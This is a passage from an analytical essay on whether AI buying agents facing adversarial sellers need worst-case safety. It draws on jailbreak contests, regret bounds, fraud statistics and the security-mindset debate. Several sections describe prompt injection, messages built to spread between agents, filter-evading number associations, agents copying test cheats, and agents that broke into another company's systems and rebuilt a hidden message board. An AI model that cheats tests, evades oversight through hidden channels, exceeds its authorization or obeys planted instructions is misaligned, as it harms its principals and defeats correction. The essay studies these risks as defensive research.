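They may also try a wider range of attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 challenges and together beat every one. On the 29 scenarios where the automated search was also tested, it broke 69%, the best person who attempted all 29 broke 75%, and the participants together broke 100%. They were competing for the prizes, so they reached this combined result without setting out to cooperate.

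A crowd of agents may be less varied than a crowd of people. In one experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. A thousand sellers running on one model could all make the same few attempts.

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents pool their findings. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's discoveries. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, these agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text developers use to measure a model's work. Agents that worked independently on the same model found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

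The experiment is only weak evidence that talking to one another made the agents better at searching. The group found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents for about four times the work, but roughly half of its 266 flaws lay outside the core code to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per token. The group's advantage came largely from its freedom to search anywhere, and independent agents might have done as well with the same freedom.

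Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is perhaps more worrying for anyone who relies on a single thorough test. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The group found about 133 flaws in the core code and the independent agents found 21, so the same calculation gives a total of about 133 × 21 / 12, or 230. The two searches together would have missed around 90 of them. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the searches were independent and that all flaws were equally easy to find. If both searches tended to pick up the same easy flaws, the true number is higher.

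Pooling may help more in a real attack. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can do more before the defenders respond, and that one agent can tell the others what kind of weakness to look for. Anderson also recounts a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and some agents reused findings that others had shared.

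The greatest advantage of a population is probably that successful attacks can be reused. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a message that works on one buying agent will often work on another that runs the same model, although different instructions or tools may prevent this. The message is less likely to work on a different model. Franco found that Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had largely separate weak points, even though one company made all three.

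If a thousand sellers split a $14,000 search, each pays $14 and earns it back on the first $40 success. But rival sellers have little reason to share the bill, because once one of them sends the resulting message to strangers, the others can copy it for free. A supplier of sales software avoids this problem because it can spread the cost of one search over all its customers.

### Whether trading partners search hard enough

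All these attackers were trying to break something, whereas a sales agent is trying to sell chairs. The leading models have also become much harder to break. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on such attacks for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about defenses until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and only 1,179 of those people broke any model. Since about three-quarters of the people trying to break a model failed, an agent pursuing a different goal may never do it.

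Sellers also get poor feedback. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and the automated search received a score for partial progress. With only a yes-or-no result, they explain, the search would have been essentially random, and a seller who learns only whether the chair sold is close to that position. (A buying agent that explains why it turned down an offer gives away more.)

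FAR.AI's random combinations give some idea of what a search without feedback can achieve. Some worked against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of a thousand worked against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors the sellers, because FAR.AI combined techniques that people had designed as attacks, while a seller mostly varies ordinary sales talk.

This objection seems right for the best-protected safeguards of the best-protected models, but it is much weaker elsewhere because the protection is narrow. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. A safeguard that nobody has worked on may therefore stay weak even as the model becomes more capable. In Franco's tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about 1% of the time for cybersecurity and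 45.6% of the time for psychological manipulation. Developers probably work less on a buying agent's resistance to false deadlines than on its refusal to help with malware.

Models' resistance to attack has also not improved steadily. Across the two kinds of attack that Franco ran on all three models, the success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. A newer attacking model may account for part of the rise between the two Fable models. The attackers were open models of about 30 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. They had no human expert to guide them, although they had been instructed to attack.

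An experiment could settle whether ordinary trade between agents is a thorough enough search to find attacks on safeguards. Today's strongest models would be the buyers, and the sellers would be instructed only to sell. Half of the sellers would keep and copy whatever messages worked. For the other half, the operator would choose at random which messages to keep, so their buyers would read just as much new text, but it would not be selected for success. *Magentic Marketplace* comes closest, but its designers supplied the manipulations themselves.

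If buyers in the first half broke spending limits or obeyed planted instructions in ways that never occurred in the second, selection would have exposed failures that ordinary use does not. If the same kinds of failure appeared in both halves and were only more frequent in the first, the premise of reach would be false for such markets. If no safeguard failed in either half but a team of experts broke the same buyers' safeguards for a few hundred dollars, the premise would hold only for deliberate attackers. Repeating the experiment with ten, a hundred and a thousand sellers, with and without shared sales records, would show how much the number of sellers and the sharing of records matter.

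## When a low failure rate is enough

If sellers do find messages that break a buying agent's safeguards, the total damage still depends on how much harm each break does. The premise of stakes is that some failures are too harmful for a low average failure rate to make up for them. There is a good argument that this is false for much of what agents do.

### Low stakes

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When a new kind of input arrives, the system may behave badly for a while, but its developer trains it on those inputs and its behavior changes before anything irreversible happens, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate every tricky case.

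Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost compared with the best decision available. Let k be the latency, meaning the number of decisions that go by before training on any one of them takes effect. Over T decisions, Christiano's goal is to lose no more than about

ρ × k × √T

compared with an aligned system. (The formula leaves out a constant.) Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working.

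Suppose the chair-buying agent can lose at most $40 on a purchase and makes a million purchases. If it learns from each purchase before the next, the formula allows a total loss of $40,000, or four cents a purchase. If a hundred purchases go by before a correction takes effect, the formula allows a total loss of $4 million, or $4 a purchase.

Quick correction also makes some attacks unprofitable. If every buyer is protected from an attack after its hundredth use, a seller who gains $40 per use makes at most $4,000. An attack that costs $14,000 to find would then lose money, but one that costs $58 would still be profitable.

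Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting as a clean subproblem for research. He splits alignment roughly into the low-stakes setting and the handling of catastrophes, and he doesn't say that the world is low-stakes. So the argument helps only where the stakes are low.

### When an opponent chooses the losses

Christiano's argument concerns inputs that change over time. Sellers pose a harder problem because they may choose inputs to cause losses. Online learning, the branch of mathematics he draws on, covers this case too.

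Suppose the firm has K policies for its agent, with different price ceilings and rules about which sellers to trust, for example. In each of T rounds, every policy would lead to a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 means $40. The sellers can set these losses however they like. They may know the firm's method and everything it has done so far, but not which policy it will draw at random in the current round.

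The firm gives each policy a weight of 1 and picks policies with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies every policy's weight by exp(−η × that policy's loss), where η is a small positive number. It therefore picks policies with high losses less and less often.

The firm's regret is the amount by which its total expected loss, F, exceeds the total loss of the best single policy, F*. To bound it, consider the sum of all the weights. At the end, this sum is at least the weight of the best policy, exp(−ηF*). It started at K, and by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, each round multiplies it by at most exp(−η × the firm's expected loss that round + η²/8). Therefore

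exp(−ηF*) ≤ K × exp(−ηF + Tη²/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

F − F* ≤ (ln K)/η + Tη/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives a total regret of at most √((T/2) ln K), or √(ln K / (2T)) per round. With 100 policies and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.0015 per round. For the chair buyer, that is about six cents per purchase, or roughly $61,000 in total.

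The proof assumes nothing about where the losses came from, so the bound holds for any sequence, including one that an opponent designs. If η shrinks over time, the firm doesn't have to know T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that the bound is then √(ln K / T), which is 0.0021 per round in this example.

Hostile inputs therefore do not by themselves make average-case standards fail. An average failure rate measured last month on ordinary messages does fail as a standard, because sellers can send different messages. But a running average over the messages that arrive already includes the attacks, and a firm that keeps learning can keep that rate low.

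But a real buying agent meets few of the guarantee's conditions exactly. The guarantee is only relative to the best of the firm's own policies, so if one hidden instruction fools all 100, the regret is zero even though the firm loses money every time. Including a safe policy, such as ordering from an approved catalog, helps because the firm is then sure to do nearly as well as the catalog. The guarantee also treats the sellers' messages as fixed, but a firm that had stuck to one policy would probably have received different ones.

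The firm must also learn after each round what all 100 policies would have lost, but usually it sees only the result of the purchase it made. A standard method for that case has a bound of √(2K ln K / T), about 0.03 per round, which is twenty times the bound for a firm that sees every policy's loss. A language model is also not a list of 100 policies. Christiano acknowledges that the usual training method has such a bound only when the loss function is convex, which it isn't for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold in practice.

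The most important condition here is that no loss can exceed 1. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses of up to L, and with the best choice of η, the bound grows in proportion to L. If one loss could be a million times larger than the rest, the bound would rise from 0.0015 per round to about 1,500, which is useless when an ordinary loss is at most 1.

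A single loss of a million, spread over a million rounds, adds 1 to the average, about 660 times the regret that the original bound allowed. For the chair buyer, one $40 million disaster costs as much as losing $40 on each of a million purchases. A more sophisticated method doesn't remove this problem. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, derives bounds that don't require knowing the range of losses beforehand, but these depend on the sum of squared payoffs, where the one disaster would count at least a million times as much as all the other losses together.

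### Payment fraud

Banks already operate under constant attack and manage fraud by its average rate. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. This was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Of 111.05 billion card payments, 17.06 million were fraudulent, or more than 46,000 a day.

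| 2024 | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Fraud as a share of value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
| Fraud as a share of payments | 0.015% | 0.002% |
| Average fraudulent payment | €76 | €2,155 |
| Share of losses that customers bore | 38% | about 85% |

Cards have a higher fraud rate than credit transfers but a much smaller loss per fraud. Banks accept the higher rate partly for convenience. They ran the stronger identity checks that European law prescribes on only 40% of electronic card payments, compared with about 77% of credit transfers by value.

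When payment systems become harder to break, criminals turn to persuading whoever has permission to use them. UK fraud losses rose 4% to £1.28 billion in 2025, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Losses from payments that the account holder never authorized fell 5%, to £703.4 million, but losses from scams in which victims sent the money themselves rose 19%, to £576.4 million. The EBA found a similar shift in Europe, where the share of credit transfer fraud that relied on manipulating the payer rose from 65% to 74% by value in a year. A buying agent with a company card also has permission to pay, so criminals can target it in the same way.

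A low rate isn't the only reason payment fraud is tolerable. Cards have spending limits, banks can block a stolen card quickly, and one stolen card doesn't usually help a thief use the next. The losses also need to be pooled. A bank with millions of customers can absorb losses at the average rate, but that average doesn't help a customer who has just lost €2,155, and customers bore most of the losses on credit transfers. A small firm with one buying agent is more like the customer than the bank.

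### Acts that nobody can undo

The firm can return chairs it didn't want, but it can't take back a customer list that its agent has emailed to a stranger, and later training won't help the customers on that list.

Suppose a firm worth $10 million has an agent that earns it $11 per action, but each action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the firm. The expected loss is $10 per action, so the agent makes an average profit of $1. Yet the firm has a 37% chance of surviving a million actions. An investor with shares in ten thousand such firms could reasonably rely on the average, provided the firms didn't all fail together, but the firm itself can't, and neither can anyone else when there is only one of whatever is at risk.

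Some irreversible acts look small at the time. Christiano's setting requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training process or seize resources from people, because either would prevent further correction. A seller could prevent correction on a smaller scale with a message that made the buying agent record overcharges as delivery fees. Each loss might be only $5, but the firm would never learn of it, so the latency k would have no limit. Christiano also warns that things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans don't understand. Capping the loss from each decision therefore doesn't make a situation low-stakes if nobody can measure the losses.

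Whether an act is reversible often depends on the system around it. A company can delay deletions by thirty days or hold a large payment overnight. Faster actions are harder to reverse, though the data on fraud in instant bank transfers are mixed. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of instant transfers in the EU countries with full data rose 98%, while the number of fraudulent ones rose 175%, according to the EBA. By value, fraud grew more slowly than transfers.

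### Many agents failing at once

Low average losses are easy to bear when failures happen a few at a time. Suppose one model runs a million buying agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a failure that costs $1,000. On average, there are 100 failures a day, which cost $100,000 in total.

If the agents fail independently, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 10, and a day with 200 failures will practically never happen. If they all fail together, the average is still 100 a day, but it consists of a million failures on one day every 27 years, at a cost of $1 billion. Even a weak connection between agents matters. For N agents with failure probability p and a correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of the daily number is

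N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r).

At r = 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 1,000. No measurement of the average rate would reveal the difference.

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's agents once picked the same branch name 18 times out of 30. Anthropic also found that in a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all stopped cooperating at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

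None of these experiments measured how often safeguards fail together, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. But an attacker can undo some of that variety by sending every agent the same message around the same time. Agents may also encounter the same harmful text without anyone sending it, for instance when they all work in one large codebase. Anderson sees this as a reason to monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, since a copy of the same model may miss whatever the agent missed.

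### Failures that spread

A failing agent can also cause other agents to fail. If it has c contacts with other agents before somebody stops it, and each contact causes a failure with probability p, it causes c × p new failures on average. The failure spreads when c × p is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

A 2% failure rate per contact, which might look excellent in a test, lets an attack spread if each compromised agent contacts 100 others. Each failure then leads to two more on average, and the tenth generation has about a thousand. At 0.5%, each failure leads to half a failure on average, and the whole outbreak involves only about two agents, including the first. Halving a failure rate normally halves the losses, but here it can keep a problem local that would otherwise affect most of the network.

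*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that listed teammates' code and marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

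Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. This is a problem for the low-stakes argument, which assumes that noticing failures makes them less frequent. Removing the failed work from view may be necessary, though Vaid did not test that.

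Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, and the file did not mark any work as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the team experiments because, apart from planting the one cheater, Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbors, so whatever led the neighbors to cheat may also have affected the agent.

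There are other reasons not to generalize too far. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a coding problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also depended heavily on context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Nobody selected the cheats to make teammates fail, so they were not hostile inputs, although an attacker could plant one for that purpose.

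A real case, the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, looks similar. Anderson recounts that some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

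The best evidence that such spread is manageable comes from Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*. They used a language model to write and repeatedly improve messages meant to persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. They tested the messages in teams of six coding agents and in long chains of agents that met in pairs and kept no memory between meetings except what they had saved in files.

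Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. The AI supremacy message took hold in teams running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not in teams running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In the chains, messages that told agents to do something, such as delete files or run a stranger's script, spread better. An agent that had copied such a message into its standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings per agent would have been enough for the number of agents carrying it to grow. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these messages as the smaller Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

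Adding one paragraph that warned agents about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all of the spread, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop new messages to get past it. Sometimes a warned agent persuaded an infected one to delete the message. On a copy of the agent forum Moltbook, the same method of developing messages produced none that spread, and on the real Moltbook they found several attempts, none very successful. They call the risk real but currently limited. They add that their search for messages was basic, and that once many agents are infected, someone may have to reset most of them at the same time.

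These results can be reconciled with Vaid's. A message that asks an agent to rewrite its own instructions and recruit others looks like a computer worm, and some models said so when they refused it, whereas a teammate's cheat that has passed the automated check looks like approved work. Warnings also helped in Vaid's experiments, but much less when the cheat was marked as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents copied the marked cheat, compared with 20% when it had no label. Spread thus seems easy to stop when the operator knows what to warn about and warns agents early, but a misleading habit that earns good results would be harder to stop.

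Some influences may spread between agents without leaving anything to warn about. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used odd associations inside a model, such as one between the number 613 and lions. They told the first of six agents to love a number and had each agent talk to the next. The researchers removed the few conversations that mentioned the associated animal, so a filter for suspicious content would have found nothing in the rest. The later agents still became more likely to name that animal as their favorite.

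The effect weakened along the chain and was small for truthfulness, the outcome that mattered. With numbers linked to lions, the first agent named lions 20 times as often as with random numbers, and the sixth about twice as often. In a chain of three agents, numbers chosen to lower truthfulness reduced the share of correct answers by only 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third, compared with numbers chosen to raise it. Instructing the model to mislead cut its score by 15 points. The model was also small and old, and a number linked to lions in one model may not be linked to them in another. Weckbecker and colleagues found a way past filters, but there is no evidence yet that anyone could do serious damage with it.

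### Which actions can run on averages

A developer can decide how much assurance an action needs by estimating the most it could lose before anyone corrects the failure:

E = ℓ × k × n.

Here ℓ is the largest loss from one act, k is the number of such acts an agent can take before somebody stops it, and n is the number of agents that the same cause could affect in that time. The figures in the table are invented.

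| Action | ℓ | k | n | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's agent buys furniture | $2,000 | 10 | 1 | $20,000 |
| The same agent buys for 5,000 firms | $2,000 | 10 | 5,000 | $100 million |
| An agent sends out a customer database | $5 million | 1 | 1 | $5 million |
| An agent writes to a memory that 500 agents use | $200 | 50 | 500 | $5 million |

A low average failure rate is enough for an action if whoever bears the loss could survive E, if losses show up in time for someone to act on them, and if the average loss is acceptable when measured with adaptive attackers included. If any of these conditions fails, the action needs worst-case assurance, or something must change so that all three hold. When a failure can spread, n has to include every agent it could reach, so writing to a shared memory, though it looks minor, comes out as harmful as leaking the database.

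The first two rows describe the same agent. A single firm might sensibly accept the risk, but the company that supplies the agent to all 5,000 firms could not. The supplier could lower E without making the model harder to fool. If each firm's bank enforced a monthly limit of $1,000, E would fall to $5 million. The limit would have to hold in the worst case, but average results would then be enough to judge the agent's choices within it.

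European payment law already works somewhat like this. A payment company may skip the stronger identity check on a remote card payment if its fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets a stricter rate for larger sums: 0.13% for payments of up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. At those limits, the expected loss is between 5 and 15 cents a payment. Payments above €500 don't qualify for this exemption, whatever the fraud rate. The thresholds don't depend on how many accounts one trick could compromise at once. A similar rule for agents would have to account for this, which would require much better estimates of n than anyone seems to have.

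## Whether the demand falls on alignment or only on security

Suppose all four premises hold for the chair-buying agent, so some seller will find a message that makes it fail and causes a loss the firm can't bear. The firm then needs better protection. Its bank could cap the card, software could check certificates, or the firm could use a model with steadier aims. Only the last changes what the agent is trying to do, which is the subject of alignment. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still hold that it concerns only security, meaning stopping outsiders from tricking or robbing a well-meaning agent.

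Before AI agents traded with one another, people were already arguing about whether alignment research needs the mindset of computer security.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Yudkowsky's position starts from optimization. The security professional in MIRI's dialogue says that security is hard because of any force that systematically selects for strange states of a system, as with the one-kilobyte inputs. On this view, the force need not be malicious or have a mind.

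The professional then describes two ways to defend a system. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset means examining the reasons for believing the system is safe and redesigning it so that fewer of those reasons could turn out to be false.

A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that somebody will read the file that holds every user's password, so they move it to a protected part of the disk, encrypt it, and hide the key somewhere else. The system can still recover the passwords, so its safety depends on attackers never making it do so. A security professional removes that dependence by storing one-way hashes instead, because a thief who reads the file then gets nothing that the system would accept as a password. As second lines of defense, the professional would still protect the file, and would add random text, called a salt, to each password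 before hashing it in case some users choose weak ones.

The dialogue also cites a real case in which companies sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever programmer might have foreseen this, but one with security mindset wouldn't have needed to, because they would have noticed the assumption that replies go nowhere and tried to avoid relying on it.

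The same contrast applies to the wholesaler who wants buying agents to reveal the most they can pay. Ordinary paranoia suggests telling the agent to keep its price ceiling secret and filtering out questions about budgets. The firm could instead give the ceiling only to the payment system, since no message can extract a number the agent doesn't have. (A seller could still work it out by lowering the price until a payment went through, so the firm would also have to limit the number of tries.)

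All of this concerns security, but Yudkowsky extended the demand to alignment. He recalled suggesting that developers measure how fast an AI system was improving itself, in case it made a breakthrough overnight. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess, because the system could suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. More generally, he argued that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, even if its developers expect the search to fail. This demand concerns what the system is trying to do, and it applies even if there are no outside attackers.

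### Pope's objection

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that applying a security mindset to alignment borrows intuitions from the wrong field. He said that most human activities aren't like computer security, and that if the mindset worked well for a wide range of problems, far more people would have practice with it. He thought it would be a terrible way to raise children to have good values.

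He also thought machine learning was too strange for analogies with older fields to be reliable. Developers can swap neighboring layers of a neural network, join parts of different networks, or double a model's size, and the result often still works. Swapping the steps of a cryptographic procedure usually ruins it, as when adding the salt after hashing a password makes the salt nearly useless.

His main point was that training has no opponent. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers move to the remaining 1%, and the measure soon blocks almost nothing. But a technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time keeps that success rate, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, doesn't look for ways around the technique.

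Pope accepted that users attack models after release, but he argued that the pressure comes from the users and not from the model, which isn't trying to break its own training. He also denied that good values require perfect resistance to attack, because enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any human act badly. He would instead judge people and AIs by whether they steer away from situations that would break their values, and he expected this to be far easier to achieve than immunity to every attack.

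He conceded that security mindset would be appropriate against a badly misaligned AI, because it would be an intelligent opponent. But the possibility of such a future opponent doesn't make today's training adversarial, so he wanted researchers to concentrate on not creating one.

Pope's argument about the 99% holds for training runs but not for inputs. Suppose a technique produces a well-meaning buying agent in 99 runs out of 100. Nothing will push that rate down. But if each of those agents mishandles 1% of sellers' messages, sellers can learn which messages those are and send only those. The agents would then fail constantly, even though the technique still produced well-meaning agents 99% of the time.

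### Whether learning itself supplies the pressure

Critics of Pope replied that training can cause this kind of trouble without reasoning against the developer. It searches a vast space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the result depends on the scoring and the data. If most of a developer's possible choices lead to a misaligned system, the developer has to examine them as suspiciously as a security professional would.

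An online essay, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, develops this reply. Developers assume that a model will learn the behavior they want and no unwanted behavior. If this assumption is false, a more powerful learner is more likely to find the unwanted behavior. The developer would then be safer with a weaker learner, just as a defender is safer against a weaker attacker.

In one of the essay's examples, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations became less fertile or slower to develop, but others ate more of their own eggs and young. Selection didn't distinguish between these ways of keeping a population small, and evolution wasn't working against Wade. In another example, a developer rewards a model for good code and penalizes it for security flaws. Eventually the model writes a program with a flaw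 that the developer can't detect and gets full reward, which reinforces writing undetectable flaws.

A reader of the essay doubted that a system has to discover a false assumption before it can do harm. A nuclear reactor built on a mistake can fail without understanding anything. An intelligent system could also know that an assumption will break down and do nothing about it.

The counterfactual test for adversarial optimization helps determine how far the reply succeeds. If a program with a hidden flaw scores only as well as a clean one, training doesn't favor it. The developer's failure to see the flaw causes training to select for it only if flawed programs score higher, perhaps because they run faster, and would have scored lower had the developer seen the flaw. So training works against its developer wherever exploiting the developer's mistakes raises the score. El and Zou's sales models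 are probably an example, since they made more false claims after training on what won over an audience. But a real opponent might hide a weakness it had found or save it for a better moment, and training does neither. A developer who discovers a mistake in the scoring can correct it, although further training may exploit the next one.

Whether training produces an opponent is a separate question. In a comment on *AI safety mindset*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital, one reader accepted the cautious assumption that a system built to maximize something might do so extremely well. But they found it much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent might produce a malicious superintelligence. The reply was that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and produced creatures with quite different goals. That example shows that a search can produce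 a mind with its own aims, but not how often gradient descent will.

### What other agents change

At least after training, agents that deal with other agents face the opponent that Pope found missing. In 2023, the people trying to break a chatbot were mostly its own users. A buying agent's user wants it to succeed, but it has to read messages from sellers who may gain when it fails. Those messages have the same effect whether or not gradient descent resembles an opponent.

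The dispute about training remains open, but it is harder to keep separate if agents keep learning. Suppose the firm's supplier retrains the buying agent on its past deals. Sellers wrote half of every conversation, so they chose part of the training data. A group of them could offer excellent prices whenever the agent skipped the certificate check, and the next version would learn to skip it. Pope himself noted that a model that kept learning from its users would be vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. The people supplying the data would reason about how to get around the safeguards, even though gradient descent still would not. The quick retraining that makes small losses bearable in Christiano's low-stakes setting therefore also gives sellers a way to influence what the agent learns.

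### Deceived, hijacked or corrupted

Suppose the buying agent overpays by $900 on each of three days. On Monday a seller shows it a forged safety certificate, and it believes the certificate is real. On Tuesday it obeys a hidden line on a product page that tells it to ignore the price ceiling. On Wednesday a sales agent argues at length that agents owe more to one another than to their owners, and the buying agent agrees and pads the order.

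The firm loses the same amount each time, but the agent is deceived on Monday, hijacked on Tuesday and corrupted on Wednesday. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask what the agent would have done if it had known all the relevant facts.

| Failure | With all the facts, the agent would have | Alignment failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived about the certificate | Refused to buy | No |
| Hijacked by the hidden line | Ignored the line, or obeyed it anyway | Only if it would have obeyed anyway |
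| Corrupted by the sales agent | Padded the order anyway | Yes |

The deceived agent wanted what the firm wanted but was wrong about the world. Arbital proposes the Omni Test, which checks whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. The deceived agent would do well on this test, because it would not have bought the chairs if it had known everything.

When an attacker deceives an agent, the failure can be partly one of alignment if the agent follows its instructions too literally. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes agents that screened email for phishing (messages that pretend to come from a trusted sender). Their instructions were to check whether domains matched, which an attacker can arrange. The models that resisted such attacks "disobeyed" by continuing to examine the content of the message. A model that noticed nothing suspicious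 was only deceived. But if a model noticed that the content was suspicious and let the message through anyway, it put the wording of its instructions above their obvious purpose. That would be a small failure of alignment, because alignment includes acting on what the principal intends.

The hijacked agent is the hardest to classify. If it thought the firm had written the hidden line, it was mistaken about a fact, and labeling its inputs better would help. But it might have obeyed even if it had known that the seller wrote the line. An agent like that serves whoever addressed it last, so it isn't aligned with the firm in any useful sense. A given model may not separate identifying who wrote an instruction from deciding whether to follow it cleanly enough for either explanation to clearly apply.

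The corrupted agent knew the price, the seller and the firm's wishes, so more knowledge wouldn't have prevented its corruption. Some agents in Vaid's experiments come close to this case, since they copied a teammate's accepted cheat against their instructions. The "accepted" mark may have deceived them about what their principal would tolerate, but that explanation works less well for the agents that copied a cheat marked as rejected.

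Pope would probably resist calling all such cases misalignment. Nobody thinks a purchasing manager disloyal for giving up a password under torture, so the existence of some pressure that breaks an agent's values can't be enough. This is right, but the kind of pressure matters. A manager who takes the first bribe that a seller offers is disloyal, even if most sellers never offer one, because resisting bribes is part of the job. Persuasion by sellers is an ordinary part of a buying agent's job too. Nor can the agent fully protect itself by steering away from dangerous inputs, as Pope suggests, since it has to read sellers' messages to buy anything. (It can end a conversation that turns strange or ask a person for help.)

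Treating every one of these as an alignment failure makes them harder to fix. The argument for doing so is that the firm cares only about what the agent does, and an agent tricked into releasing a dangerous virus is no better for having meant well. But a tool that checks certificates would have prevented Monday's loss and not Wednesday's, and steadier values wouldn't have helped the agent spot a forgery.

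If the four premises hold, the demand does fall on alignment, but in a limited form. An agent has to stay loyal to its principal under the pressure that counterparts in its line of work can apply within their budgets. So far, there is more evidence that agents can be deceived or hijacked than that they can be corrupted. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, for example, a short warning stopped nearly all the spread of harmful ideas.

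### A theorem about rare behavior

If training could make corruption rare enough, it might seem that nobody would have to worry about opponents. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that seems to rule this out. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P− + (1 − α) × P+.

P is the probability the model assigns to a text, P− is a badly behaved component, and P+ is a well-behaved one. The weight of the bad component before any prompt is α, which alignment training makes small. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

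The theorem needs α to be above zero and makes two further assumptions. The bad component must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before. The two components must also stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence from the bad component favors it over the good one by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The prompt needs about

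(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences.

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing in the manner of the bad component are

α/(1 − α) × P−(s)/P+(s).

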